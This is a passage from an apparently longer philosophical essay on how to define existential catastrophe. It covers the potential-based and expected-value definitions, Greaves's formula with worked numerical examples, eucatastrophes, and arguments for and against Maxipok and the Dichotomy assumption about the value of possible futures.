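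This criticism applies most clearly to Bostrom's definition. Cremer and Kemp imagine people living sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom would classify this as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. He doesn't have to hold that the two are equally bad, but he does have to hold that both lose most of what makes the future worth having. Someone who cares mainly about equality, virtue or freedom might consider those billion years a success.

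Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold the techno-utopian view. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. This is weak evidence about public opinion. The second survey covered only people who had joined an association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many others would accept transhumanist ideas, and that a view can be unrepresentative without being false. But the objection holds even if the view is common, as long as reasonable people reject it and a definition presented as covering all of humanity assumes it.

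Ord can reply that he deliberately left the content of "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where existential risk is very low, and then take its time over a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future to aim for. People who disagree about the best future can agree to keep their options open until then. His remark about locking in the present state is also conditional. Whether a permanent plateau is a catastrophe depends on how much better things could have been, and the definition doesn't settle that.

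This works as a defence of the wording. The phrase "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" does not require anyone to want space settlement or digital minds, so someone who thinks the best future is a quiet agricultural one can use the definition without contradiction.

Cremer and Kemp answer that the definition still depends on those values in practice. Ord's final chapter focuses on expansion into space, and he counts the permanent loss of civilisation as an existential catastrophe without, they say, explaining why a world without agriculture would have so little potential. The chapter on space seems to be weak evidence against him, since an author's hopes aren't part of a definition. A defender could answer the point about collapse by appealing to options again. An industrial society can choose to live more simply, but foragers who can never rebuild can't choose to industrialise,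 and they can't deflect an asteroid. That argument doesn't require transhumanism, though it does assume that having the choice matters a good deal.

They also ask how we could identify threats to our potential before the Long Reflection has decided what that potential is, and they give part of the answer. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike might remove many plausibly good futures at once. People with very different values can agree that events like these are threats without settling what the best future would be.

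The reply fails when the only way to prevent one loss of options is to accept another. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could present this problem. Someone who expects such systems to kill everyone, and who sees little value in a high-technology future, will think the ban protects humanity's potential. But Ord himself gives an irrevocable end to further technological progress as an example of how locking in the present state could be an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on AI alone wouldn't go that far, but a transhumanist might think it comes close. These two people could agree on every fact about what the ban would do and still disagree about whether it protects humanity's potential. A temporary ban would be easier to agree on because it leaves the decision to later people, but some choices can't be postponed.

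Keeping options open isn't neutral either. Someone certain that their religion is true may think its permanent establishment would fulfil humanity's potential, where Ord sees a dystopia. Cremer and Kemp point out that calling any future dystopian requires a value judgement, and that we can't wait for the Long Reflection to make it. They even see an advantage in Bostrom's version, because its values are visible and readers can reject or correct for them. When an author leaves "potential" undefined, both readers and the author may fail to notice which values decided a particular case. Value judgements may also go unnoticed in any probability given for existential catastrophe, which partly reflects the estimator's view of which futures would be a waste.

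Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures. For the ethics, they suggest starting with a list of dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Agreeing on that list should be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. The list would probably include a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people live badly, but not the comfortable plateau. Anyone who calls the plateau an existential catastrophe would then have to say what better future it rules out, and why that future is so much better.

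## Defining it as a large loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that leads to "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They arrived at this definition by considering a takeover by a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. They find it strange to say that the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because the term would then leave out exactly the kind of event we should try to prevent. But they also find it strange to say that it is one, because if humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. They think the problem comes from treating potential as something humanity either has or has lost, when "potential isn't binary".

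On this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, even if humanity later escapes. One regime can also involve two existential catastrophes. Suppose the future was worth 100 in expectation before the takeover and is worth 1 afterwards, because there is a 1 percent chance of full recovery. If that chance disappears, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this second loss too, although it is 99 times smaller than the first, because it is all that was left. Whether a loss counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on its size relative to the expected value that remained before it.

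### Judging by results or by prospects

A simpler definition would leave out the word "expected". Greaves considers calling an event an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She calls this an "ex post" definition because it depends on how things turn out, whereas expected value is "ex ante" because it depends on the prospects beforehand.

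On the ex post definition, nobody can be certain at the time which events are existential catastrophes. People living just after a takeover that left a 1 percent chance of escape could say only that it was 99 percent likely to have been one. They could still estimate the risk of such takeovers and try to reduce it, so this isn't a serious defect.

Under this definition, even a trivial act can be an existential catastrophe. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, and the small change in the stranger's day affects when a child is conceived and therefore who is born. A century later, one of that child's descendants founds a permanent totalitarian state that would never have existed otherwise. Helping the stranger led to the loss of most of the future's value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but possibly right. It gives nobody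 a reason to stop helping strangers, because refusing to help could lead to disaster just as easily and unpredictably.

Counting only the harm within an event would exclude helping a stranger across the road, but it would also exclude extinctions and takeovers. Another repair is to say that an event "brings about" a loss only if the causal route is reasonably predictable. Greaves points out that this is already close to an ex ante definition, and that it may be more natural to use expected value. Helping the stranger makes no predictable difference to humanity's prospects, so it no longer counts.

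The two definitions also differ on a regime that was almost certain to last but happens to fall after ten years. The takeover was an existential catastrophe if judged by prospects, but not if judged by results. A historian might prefer to judge by results, but someone deciding what to prevent needs to judge by prospects, because they have to decide before the results are known.

### Greaves's formula

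Greaves states the expected-value definition as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

The symbols have these meanings:

- V assigns each possible future a number for how good it is.
- p assigns each possible future a probability, before anyone supposes that C happens.
- E[V, p] is the expected value, the average of V weighted by the probabilities in p.
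- p_C is what p becomes when we suppose that C happens.
- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is what p becomes when we suppose X.
- α (alpha) is a fraction below 1 that sets how large the loss must be.

The left side is the expected value lost if C occurs. The bracket on the right is the loss from immediate extinction, which Greaves uses to measure the value of humanity's future. This measure leaves out value that doesn't depend on us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. It also makes the zero point of the scale irrelevant, since adding 1,000 to the value of every future changes neither side.

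Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation and extinction is worth 0. A totalitarian regime then takes over the world. For simplicity, assume that a future spent under the regime is worth 0 and that a full recovery would restore the 100.

| Chance of full recovery | Expected value after the takeover | Loss | Counts at α = 0.5? | Counts at α = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | yes | yes |
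| 40% | 40 | 60 | yes | no |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | no | no |

Greaves says that α might be 90 percent but that 50 percent would also be reasonable. The regime with a 40 percent chance of recovery is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent, but not if it is 90 percent. She doesn't regard this imprecision as a fault, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

A loss can also be greater than the whole value of the future. If life under the regime were so cruel that the expected value fell to −50, the loss from the takeover would be 150, which is worse than extinction.

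The formula doesn't work for someone who expects the future to be bad overall. Suppose the expected value of the future is −100 and extinction is worth 0. The bracket on the right is then −100, so with α at 0.5 an event qualifies if the loss it causes is greater than −50. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad.

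Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), objects that an expected-value definition needs further premises about what the future is worth now. Suppose two people agree that a certain regime would leave humanity with a future worth 15. One thinks the future was worth 80 before the regime took over, so the loss is 81 percent, while the other thinks it was worth 20, so the loss is 25 percent. Although they agree about the future under the regime, only the first would call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

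### Telling bad news from bad events

The formula requires us to suppose that an event happens, which we can do in more than one way. We also have to decide whose probabilities to use. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the evidence available to a person at a given time supports each possibility. These can differ from how confident the person actually is. If we used the person's actual confidence instead, and looked for events that lowered it, a bad day that made someone much gloomier about humanity's prospects might count as an existential catastrophe.

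Greaves shows that comparing the person's evidential probabilities before and after the event fails even for extinction, because afterwards nobody is left whose expectations could have fallen. So she starts from the person's current probabilities and asks how supposing the event would change them. One way to do this is conditioning, and another is counterfactual imaging. Her case "Secret lock-in" shows how they differ.

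In this case, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Greaves asks how we should describe everyone else finding out. The discovery would be terrible news, but it seems wrong to call it an existential catastrophe, since the catastrophe happened when the regime took over.

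Suppose that, on the public's evidence before the discovery, there are 100 equally likely possibilities. In 80 of them the regime will fall and the future is worth 100, and in the other 20 the regime is permanent and the future is worth 0, so the expected value is 80. Suppose also that convincing evidence of permanence would come out in 10 of the 20, and that convincing but false evidence is so unlikely in the 80 that we can ignore it.

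- To condition on the discovery, we discard every possibility in which it doesn't happen and spread the probability over those that remain. Only 10 possibilities remain, and the regime is permanent in all of them. The expected value falls from 80 to 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.
- To image on the discovery, we keep all 100 possibilities and ask what would happen in each one if the evidence came out. Evidence can't make a regime permanent. In 80 of the possibilities people would now believe something false, but the regime could still fall. The expected value stays at 80, so the discovery doesn't count.

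This assumes that people would keep resisting. If the discovery made them give up, even in the 80 possibilities where they would have won, imaging would include that loss, because the discovery would have caused it.

The same distinction appears in decision theory, in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but it can't cause it to be there. Taking one box therefore looks better if we condition on each choice, while taking both looks better if we use counterfactual imaging.

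Greaves prefers imaging, though she doesn't think calling the discovery a catastrophe would do much harm. It wouldn't lead anyone to waste effort on preventing the discovery, because there is plausibly no way to make that bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

Her proposal also answers another of Carlsmith's objections, that if the definition uses subjective expected value, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe. Learning this would lower our expectations without changing the size of the universe, so imaging on our learning it leaves the expected value roughly unchanged. Carlsmith also wants a standard for judging expected value, so that "50 percent likely to be an existential catastrophe" isn't just a report of someone's uncertainty about their own opinion. He suggests asking what the person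 would conclude after thinking about it for six months. Evidential probabilities serve a similar purpose, since there can be a fact about what the evidence supports even if nobody has worked it out yet.

### Using objective chances instead

Cotton-Barratt and Ord dealt with bad news differently, by specifying objective probabilities so that a discovery wouldn't itself count as a catastrophe. One of them explained this in an online discussion of their report, after a commenter raised the example of a comet. If an astronomer finds a comet heading for the Earth, everyone's estimate of humanity's prospects collapses, even though the comet was already on its way.

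Other commenters doubted that such probabilities exist. The reply was that a reader could instead imagine the probabilities of an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. A perfectly informed observer would know how everything turns out, so expected value would equal actual value, and helping a stranger across the road could again be an existential catastrophe.

In Greaves's version with objective chances, an existential catastrophe happens between two times if the expected value, calculated from the chances at each time, falls by more than the fraction α of what humanity's future was worth at the earlier time. Nobody has to suppose anything, because the chances themselves change. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery collapses when the regime becomes permanent, whether or not anyone knows, and the later discovery doesn't lower it further.

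These can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always has a chance of 1 and nothing that happens can lower the expected value. Greaves looks instead to theories that describe the world in less detail. Even in a deterministic world, a fair coin has, in a sense, an even chance of landing heads. In the same sense, there might have been a substantial chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put that chance at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But it is hard to say which level of description to use. Biology, psychology and the social sciences all describe the world in less detail than physics, and the chance that a regime will fall may depend on which of them we use.

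Objective chances do have an advantage for catastrophes that have already happened. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, everyone has known this since, and someone asks in 2023 whether it was an existential catastrophe. With evidential probabilities, the loss of expected value is zero, because the evidence already includes the takeover and so supposing it changes nothing. Objective chances avoid this problem, since we compare the chances before the takeover with the chances after it. Greaves suggests that those using evidential probabilities should ask about the evidence available before the takeover. She also notes that philosophers of science have a similar problem, since a fact that scientists already know can't raise the probability of a new theory, yet may still seem to support it. A solution to that problem would probably work here too.

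Another reason to favour chances is that evidential verdicts depend on how we describe the event. Suppose that before the takeover in Secret lock-in the future was worth 100, and that the public's evidence gives any new dictatorship a 20 percent chance of being permanent. If we describe the event only as a dictatorship taking over, the expected value falls to 80, and a loss of 20 percent isn't enough for an existential catastrophe. If we describe it as a dictatorship taking over *with technology that makes it permanent*, the expected value falls to 0, and the same event counts as one. If we use chances, the loss of expected value is the same under both descriptions.

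Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because the choice of level makes chances complicated, though she thinks readers could reasonably choose otherwise. Evidential probabilities seem better for planning, since people can act only on the evidence they have. The case for chances is stronger when we want to describe what happened to humanity's prospects, including things nobody noticed.

### Events that greatly raise expected value

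If a large fall in expected value is an existential catastrophe, a large rise is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe". They borrow the word from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. "Existential hope" is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes the regime that had left it a 1 percent chance of recovery, the expected value rises from 1 back to 100. The escape is then a eucatastrophe that offsets the loss, but the takeover still counts as a catastrophe.

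The origin of life may be an actual example of a large rise in expected value, since the Earth's future was probably worth much less before it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these weren't inevitable. Greaves mentions the Industrial Revolution as another past candidate, and the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future ones. Her definition requires the rise to be at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future.

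Preventing a catastrophe and bringing about a eucatastrophe can be the same project. Greaves shows this with a simple model, to which we can add numbers. Suppose the future would be worth 100 with some development S, 10 without it, and 0 in the case of extinction.

- If S has a 50 percent chance, the expected value is 55. Learning to suppose S raises it by 45, and supposing that S fails lowers it by 45, which is 82 percent of the total. Making S more likely both reduces existential risk (with α at 0.5) and increases existential hope.
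- If S has a 99 percent chance, the expected value is 99.1. Supposing S adds only 0.9, but supposing that it fails takes away 89.1. Failure would be a catastrophe, but success would be roughly what we expected anyway.
- If S has a 1 percent chance, the expected value is 10.9. Supposing S adds 89.1, and supposing that it fails takes away only 0.9. Success would be a eucatastrophe, and failure wouldn't be a catastrophe.

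In all three cases failure leaves humanity with a future worth 10, but whether that failure is an existential catastrophe depends on how likely success was. Bostrom's definition instead compares the outcome with the best we could achieve, so missing a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe. Greaves adds that never settling space might not count for another reason, since it is hard to call something that never happens an event.

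In the same online discussion, a commenter objected that an unlikely but extremely good outcome could supply most of the expected value. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 99 percent chance of a future worth 1. The expected value is about 101. An event that removes the 1 percent chance destroys 99 percent of that value, even though the most likely future is unchanged. The reply was that Bostrom has this kind of case in mind, since humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy and that chance may carry much of the expected value. Someone who finds the result unacceptable may really be objecting to the rule of maximising expected value. Greaves says that people who favour another decision theory can replace expected value with whatever measure of prospects their theory uses.

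### Large losses that don't last

The definition so far does not require the loss to be permanent. It therefore includes Greaves's example of a sadist who briefly tortures an astronomical number of people, which could be as great a loss as extinction. Greaves adds the word "permanent" to her preferred definition to exclude such cases.

She notes that "permanent" is ambiguous. In one sense the loss is permanent, because the value of the whole future from the 2020s onwards will always be lower than it would have been without the sadist. To exclude the case, we have to assess the value of the future from each later date. From 2200 onwards, the future is worth as much as it would have been without the sadist.

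Adding "permanent" could also bring back the problem that led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to use expected value. If humanity escapes the regime, its expected value recovers, so the loss wasn't permanent. We can avoid this problem by judging permanence by prospects too. At the time of the takeover, we can expect the future from any later date to be worth far less than it would have been, because the regime will probably still be in power. The loss therefore counts as permanent even if people overthrow the regime ten years later.

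Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greaves's paper in 2024, argues that the requirement of permanence may exclude human extinction itself. If another intelligent and sentient species evolved on Earth and did about as well as we would have, the loss would be temporary. Grilo assumes that if a repeat of the asteroid impact that caused the last mass extinction, 66 million years ago, wiped out humanity, another such species would take 132 million years on average to appear. He also assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years. If the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that no such species appears in time is e^(−1,000/132), or about 0.05 percent.

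This number is much more precise than the evidence behind it. Grilo bases the average on the single interval between the last mass extinction and us, and however unlikely our evolution had been, we would still be here to measure that interval. But the point about the definition doesn't depend on the number. If X means the extinction of *Homo sapiens* alone and successors would recover 90 of the 100, immediate extinction loses only 10 in value. With α at 0.5, any permanent loss greater than 5 would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves reads "humanity" as all Earth-originating intelligent and sentient life, which keeps the benchmark from shrinking in this way. On that reading, though, an asteroid that killed every human might not be an existential catastrophe.

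### Where to set the cut-off

Greaves claims that definitions based on potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions based on expected value. Carlsmith leaves this open and uses a definition based on a drastic reduction in the value of the paths along which civilisation "could realistically develop". But which paths are realistic depends on their probability, so applying his definition seems to require much the same calculation as an expected-value definition.

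If Greaves is right, vague phrases such as "drastic" loss and "destruction" of potential are rough ways of choosing α. Other writers choose very different cut-offs. A footnote in Forethought's *better futures* equates an existential catastrophe with a "near-total loss of value", which suggests an α close to 1. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the long term to attend to "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. Grand challenges include changes for the better, and MacAskill and Assadi don't call all of them existential, but they measure them on essentially the same scale. In the regime example, a loss of 0.1 is enough for a grand challenge, while an existential catastrophe requires a loss of more than 50 or more than 90, depending on α.

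Cremer and Kemp complain that nobody has said how large the loss must be or how likely it must be to last, and that this makes the definitions unfit for rigorous risk assessment. Greaves's formula largely deals with the question of how likely the loss must be to last, because the expected value already includes the chance of recovery and no separate threshold is needed. The required size of the loss still depends on the choice of α. An assessor could state a value for α and apply it consistently, which would make the results easier to check, but another assessor could choose a different value without making a mistake. Both would also have to say what they count as valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord deliberately leave that to the reader, so disagreements about which futures are good affect this definition as well as those based on potential.

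No value of α marks a change in the events themselves. With α at 0.9, a regime with a 9 percent chance of falling is an existential catastrophe and one with an 11 percent chance is not, although the losses are 91 and 89 percent of expected value. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes a similar point about calling a state "unrecoverable" once recovery is understood as a matter of probability. The paper recommends keeping categories for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, and avoiding them for things that differ mainly in amount, like mountains and hills. Under the expected-value definition, existential catastrophes differ from other losses only in amount. The term is useful for the largest losses, but someone choosing which of the two regimes to prevent should ignore it and compare the size of each loss, how likely each regime is to arise,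 and the cost of preventing it.

Even if possible futures fell into two groups, one very good and the other nearly worthless, there would still be no sharp boundary. Every future in the regime example was worth either 100 or 0, but the losses ranged from 40 to 99 because the chance of ending up in the good group can take any value.

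## Whether possible futures fall into two groups

Whether futures fall into two groups matters when comparing policies. Suppose the best future is worth 100, and a planner knows only that policy A has a 90 percent chance of a good future and policy B an 80 percent chance. If every bad future is worth 0 to 2 and every good one 98 to 100, A is worth about 88 to 90 and B about 78 to 80, so the planner can choose A without knowing anything else.

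Now suppose that futures can be worth anything from 0 to 100, and that "good" means above 50. Policy A could then be worth anything from 45 to 95, and B anything from 40 to 90. The two probabilities hardly help the planner choose, because the planner doesn't know how good the good futures are.

In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, Bostrom wrote that his concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He thought it would be less useful if many roughly equally plausible scenarios varied continuously in value. He gave two reasons to expect something like two groups: extinction is close to all or nothing, and many civilisations that are good enough might approach the best possible course over time.

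### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In 2003 he wrote more emphatically that for risk-neutral total utilitarians, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

MacAskill and Assadi agree that effects on the far future matter most, but they deny that reducing existential risk is the only good way to improve it. They compare any action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money, and split the difference in expected value into two parts:

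ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

- P_x and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under the action and under the baseline.
- K_x and K_b are the expected values of the future under each, given that no existential catastrophe happens.
- The value of a future with an existential catastrophe is set at zero.

The first part is the action's "existential impact", the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its "trajectory impact", the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the first.

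Their main example is a choice about world government. In it, advanced bioweapons enable small terrorist groups to kill everyone, and there is a 1 percent risk that one does so this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all later times.

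If we set K_b at 1, then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world would be better off without the government. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it, because a 5 percent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe at any cut-off α that Maxipok's users have in mind. The government would be worth having if it reduced later value by less than 1 percent, or if the risk it removed were greater than 5 percent.

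A single case like this can't refute a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi therefore restate Maxipok as the general claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90 percent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 percent.

They think the main support for this claim is an assumption they call Dichotomy, which concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Under Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one at low or near-zero value and one at high value, and nothing we do can move outcomes anywhere else. Dichotomy leads to Maxipok if we also assume that we can meaningfully change the probability of the low cluster and that differences within a cluster are tiny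 compared with the gap between the two.

Dichotomy looks doubtful on its face, because a permanent dictator could make the world as good as possible, as bad as possible or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless take three arguments for Dichotomy seriously.

### Convergence on a near-best society

Bostrom's remark about approaching the best course suggests one of these arguments. As MacAskill and Assadi understand it, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of what is possible would go on to achieve 90 percent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Societies above some ethical threshold would drift towards the best possible future, and those below it towards a worthless one.

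An economic version of the argument doesn't require people to be especially moral. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 1,000 × ln(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Each extra unit of selfish spending adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each unit of moral spending adds the same amount. With 1,000 units of wealth, this person spends everything on themselves. With a million, they still spend only 1,000 on themselves and the other 99.9 percent on doing good. If they cared only a hundredth as much about doing good, they would still spend 90 percent on it. If future people are immensely rich, even a weak moral preference might determine how they use most of their resources.

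MacAskill and Assadi reply that selfish desires don't always level off. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems the way others collect stamps. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, their combined demand for wealth has no limit.

Moral spending may not do any good either. People could devote a galaxy to building temples to a god who doesn't exist. A dictator might discover what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. These replies show that wealth and time don't guarantee convergence, though not that convergence is unlikely.

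### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy might also be true because very good futures are easy to reach. Suppose the value of the world is tanh(W), where W is total welfare in some suitable unit and tanh rises steeply from zero and then flattens just below 1. A world with W = 2 has a value of 0.96, and one with W = 6 has more than 0.999. Tripling the welfare adds less than 0.04 to the value, so every large, happy civilisation has almost the same value.

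This fits some common intuitions. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. Few of us would trade it for a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of a better future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction, however good that better future was.

But the ceiling must be neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, most futures fall far short of it, and if it is too low, we are already near it and have little to gain from a long future. What the ceiling applies to also matters. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over such a small range, so someone with this view would in practice value extra welfare at a nearly constant rate, as if there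 were no ceiling.

Bad futures cause a further problem, because there is no obvious limit to how bad things can get. A solar system full of beings in agony would be terrible, and ten such systems seem about ten times worse. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star is already nearly as good as a future can be, filling all of them with suffering would be around 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a minuscule chance of that would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and people who believed this might want to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

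### How narrow the target is

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues more broadly that very good futures are hard to reach. It defines a eutopia as a future at least 90 percent as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve, and a "mostly-great" future as one at least 50 percent as good. It calls a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures are mostly great by that view's standards, and "fussy" if few are, assuming that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes.

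A future could be rich, free and popular with its inhabitants and still contain a mistake that destroys most of its value. For example, people might own huge numbers of conscious digital beings and treat them as software. Or they might give digital beings full voting rights and soon lose control of society to them, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. They might also fill the world with machines that feel constant bliss, which could be the best possible use of resources if pleasure is all that matters, but close to worthless if friendship, knowledge and achievement matter too.

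Forethought illustrates this by treating the future's value as the product of several factors. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but the one low score reduces their product to 0.021. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, but only about 1.5 percent of futures are worth even half that much, and just over half are worth less than 0.01.

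This is a toy model, but it shows that very good futures can be rare even if futures don't fall into two groups. Probability is highest near zero and declines smoothly from there, with no second cluster.

A ceiling on value doesn't necessarily make a view easygoing either. Suppose we score good and bad things separately, with a limit on each, and that a utopia around one star is halfway to the limit for good things. If we treat bad things symmetrically, one star's worth of suffering is halfway to the limit for bad things. A civilisation with 10²² wonderful star systems and one hellish one then loses about half its value because of the hellish one. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the view becomes easygoing but has another odd result. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled a much larger amount of happiness, adding one utopian star system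 would raise the total from no better than extinction to mostly great.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks that many things have to go right, but his view is much closer to Dichotomy. In an earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*, he argues that reaching a great future takes many correct decisions, which people are extremely unlikely to make by chance. Great futures therefore mostly come from a reliably good decision-making process, which would probably get nearly everything right. He expects a cluster of great futures of roughly similar value, a cluster worth close to nothing, and a small chance of hellish futures. Some futures are moderately good or bad, but their value is small compared with that of the great and hellish ones.

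The disagreement is largely about whether the factors are independent. If all five factors in the toy model always had the same score, about 25 percent of futures would be worth more than 0.24, compared with 1.5 percent when they are independent. But futures would form two clusters only if we also assume that a society either has a reliable way of correcting its mistakes or doesn't, with little in between. Cotton-Barratt calls his picture a cartoon, and says he mostly accepts that good reasoning leads to similar moral conclusions. Someone who doubts this claim has much less reason to expect a second cluster.

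### Whether the best uses of resources are far better

The remaining argument for Dichotomy applies even if value has no ceiling and societies don't converge. Suppose some use of matter and energy produces at least a thousand times as much value as the ordinary good uses that future people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi call this use "valorium". A society that devoted its resources to valorium would create an enormously good future, and the future of any other society would be close to worthless by comparison.

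They warn that we can't support this by pointing out that nearly all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost no possible arrangements of metal are cars, but car factories still make cars. We have to compare the best use of matter with what people are likely to do with it, and there isn't much evidence about that.

Some evidence comes from reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, people's perception of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are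 far better than others.

We can also ask people whether they would prefer ten years as good as their best experiences so far, or three days of the best experience physically possible followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so someone who prefers the ten years seems to be judging that the best possible experience isn't 1,200 times better than the best they have had. But they may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Humans also didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, so other minds might be capable of being far happier. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about the whole claim, which seems right given how little we can learn about future minds from any of this.

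### Dividing the future

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently. Suppose groups that produce valorium control 30 percent of the resources, and the other groups' uses are a thousandth as good. The future is worth about 30 percent of the maximum. With other shares it could be worth 5 percent or 80 percent, so MacAskill and Assadi think dividing resources this way undermines Dichotomy. Individuals could also split their own resources between valorium and other uses.

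This also gives people something to influence besides survival. In the example, raising the valorium producers' share from 30 to 31 percent adds 1 percent of the maximum if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds only 0.3 percent of the maximum, because the future it would save is worth 30 percent of the maximum. But raising the share by a point might be much harder than reducing the risk by a point.

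Division could also make futures more alike. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where Forethought posted a summary, imagined a vast number of groups instead of a few. If 10,000 equally large groups each had an independent 30 percent chance of producing valorium, the share that did would nearly always be between 29 and 31 percent. Futures would then form two clusters, one near zero and one near 30 percent. But the groups probably wouldn't be independent, since they would come from the same civilisation and might rely on similar AI systems. A change in that civilisation's values before it spread could raise or lower all their chances together.

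In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt accepts that a divided universe could have an intermediate value, but thinks trade makes this less likely. Groups that want different things can exchange resources so that each gets more of what it values, which could bring a divided future closer to the best possible one. How close depends on what the groups want. If two of them want to use the same star system in incompatible ways, trade can't satisfy both.

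### Averaging over uncertainty

Most people should be unsure whether any of these arguments for Dichotomy is right, and that uncertainty can itself lead to a distribution that isn't dichotomous. Suppose we give 50 percent credence to a theory on which futures are worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and 50 percent to a theory on which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. We should then assign about a 25 percent chance to 0, a 25 percent chance to 100, and a 50 percent chance to something in between.

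MacAskill and Assadi recognise that, despite doubting Dichotomy, perhaps we should act as if it is true if much more is at stake in that case. They find little reason to think the stakes are higher if societies converge or value has an upper limit. On some ways of comparing moral theories, the stakes are higher if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. But the same reasoning then favours still more extreme theories. Suppose each theory in a series makes the best use of resources 100 times better than the previous theory does, but is only ten times less likely. Each then contributes ten times as much to the expected value as the one before, so the total grows without limit and would be hard to base any priority on.

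### Whether lesser changes last

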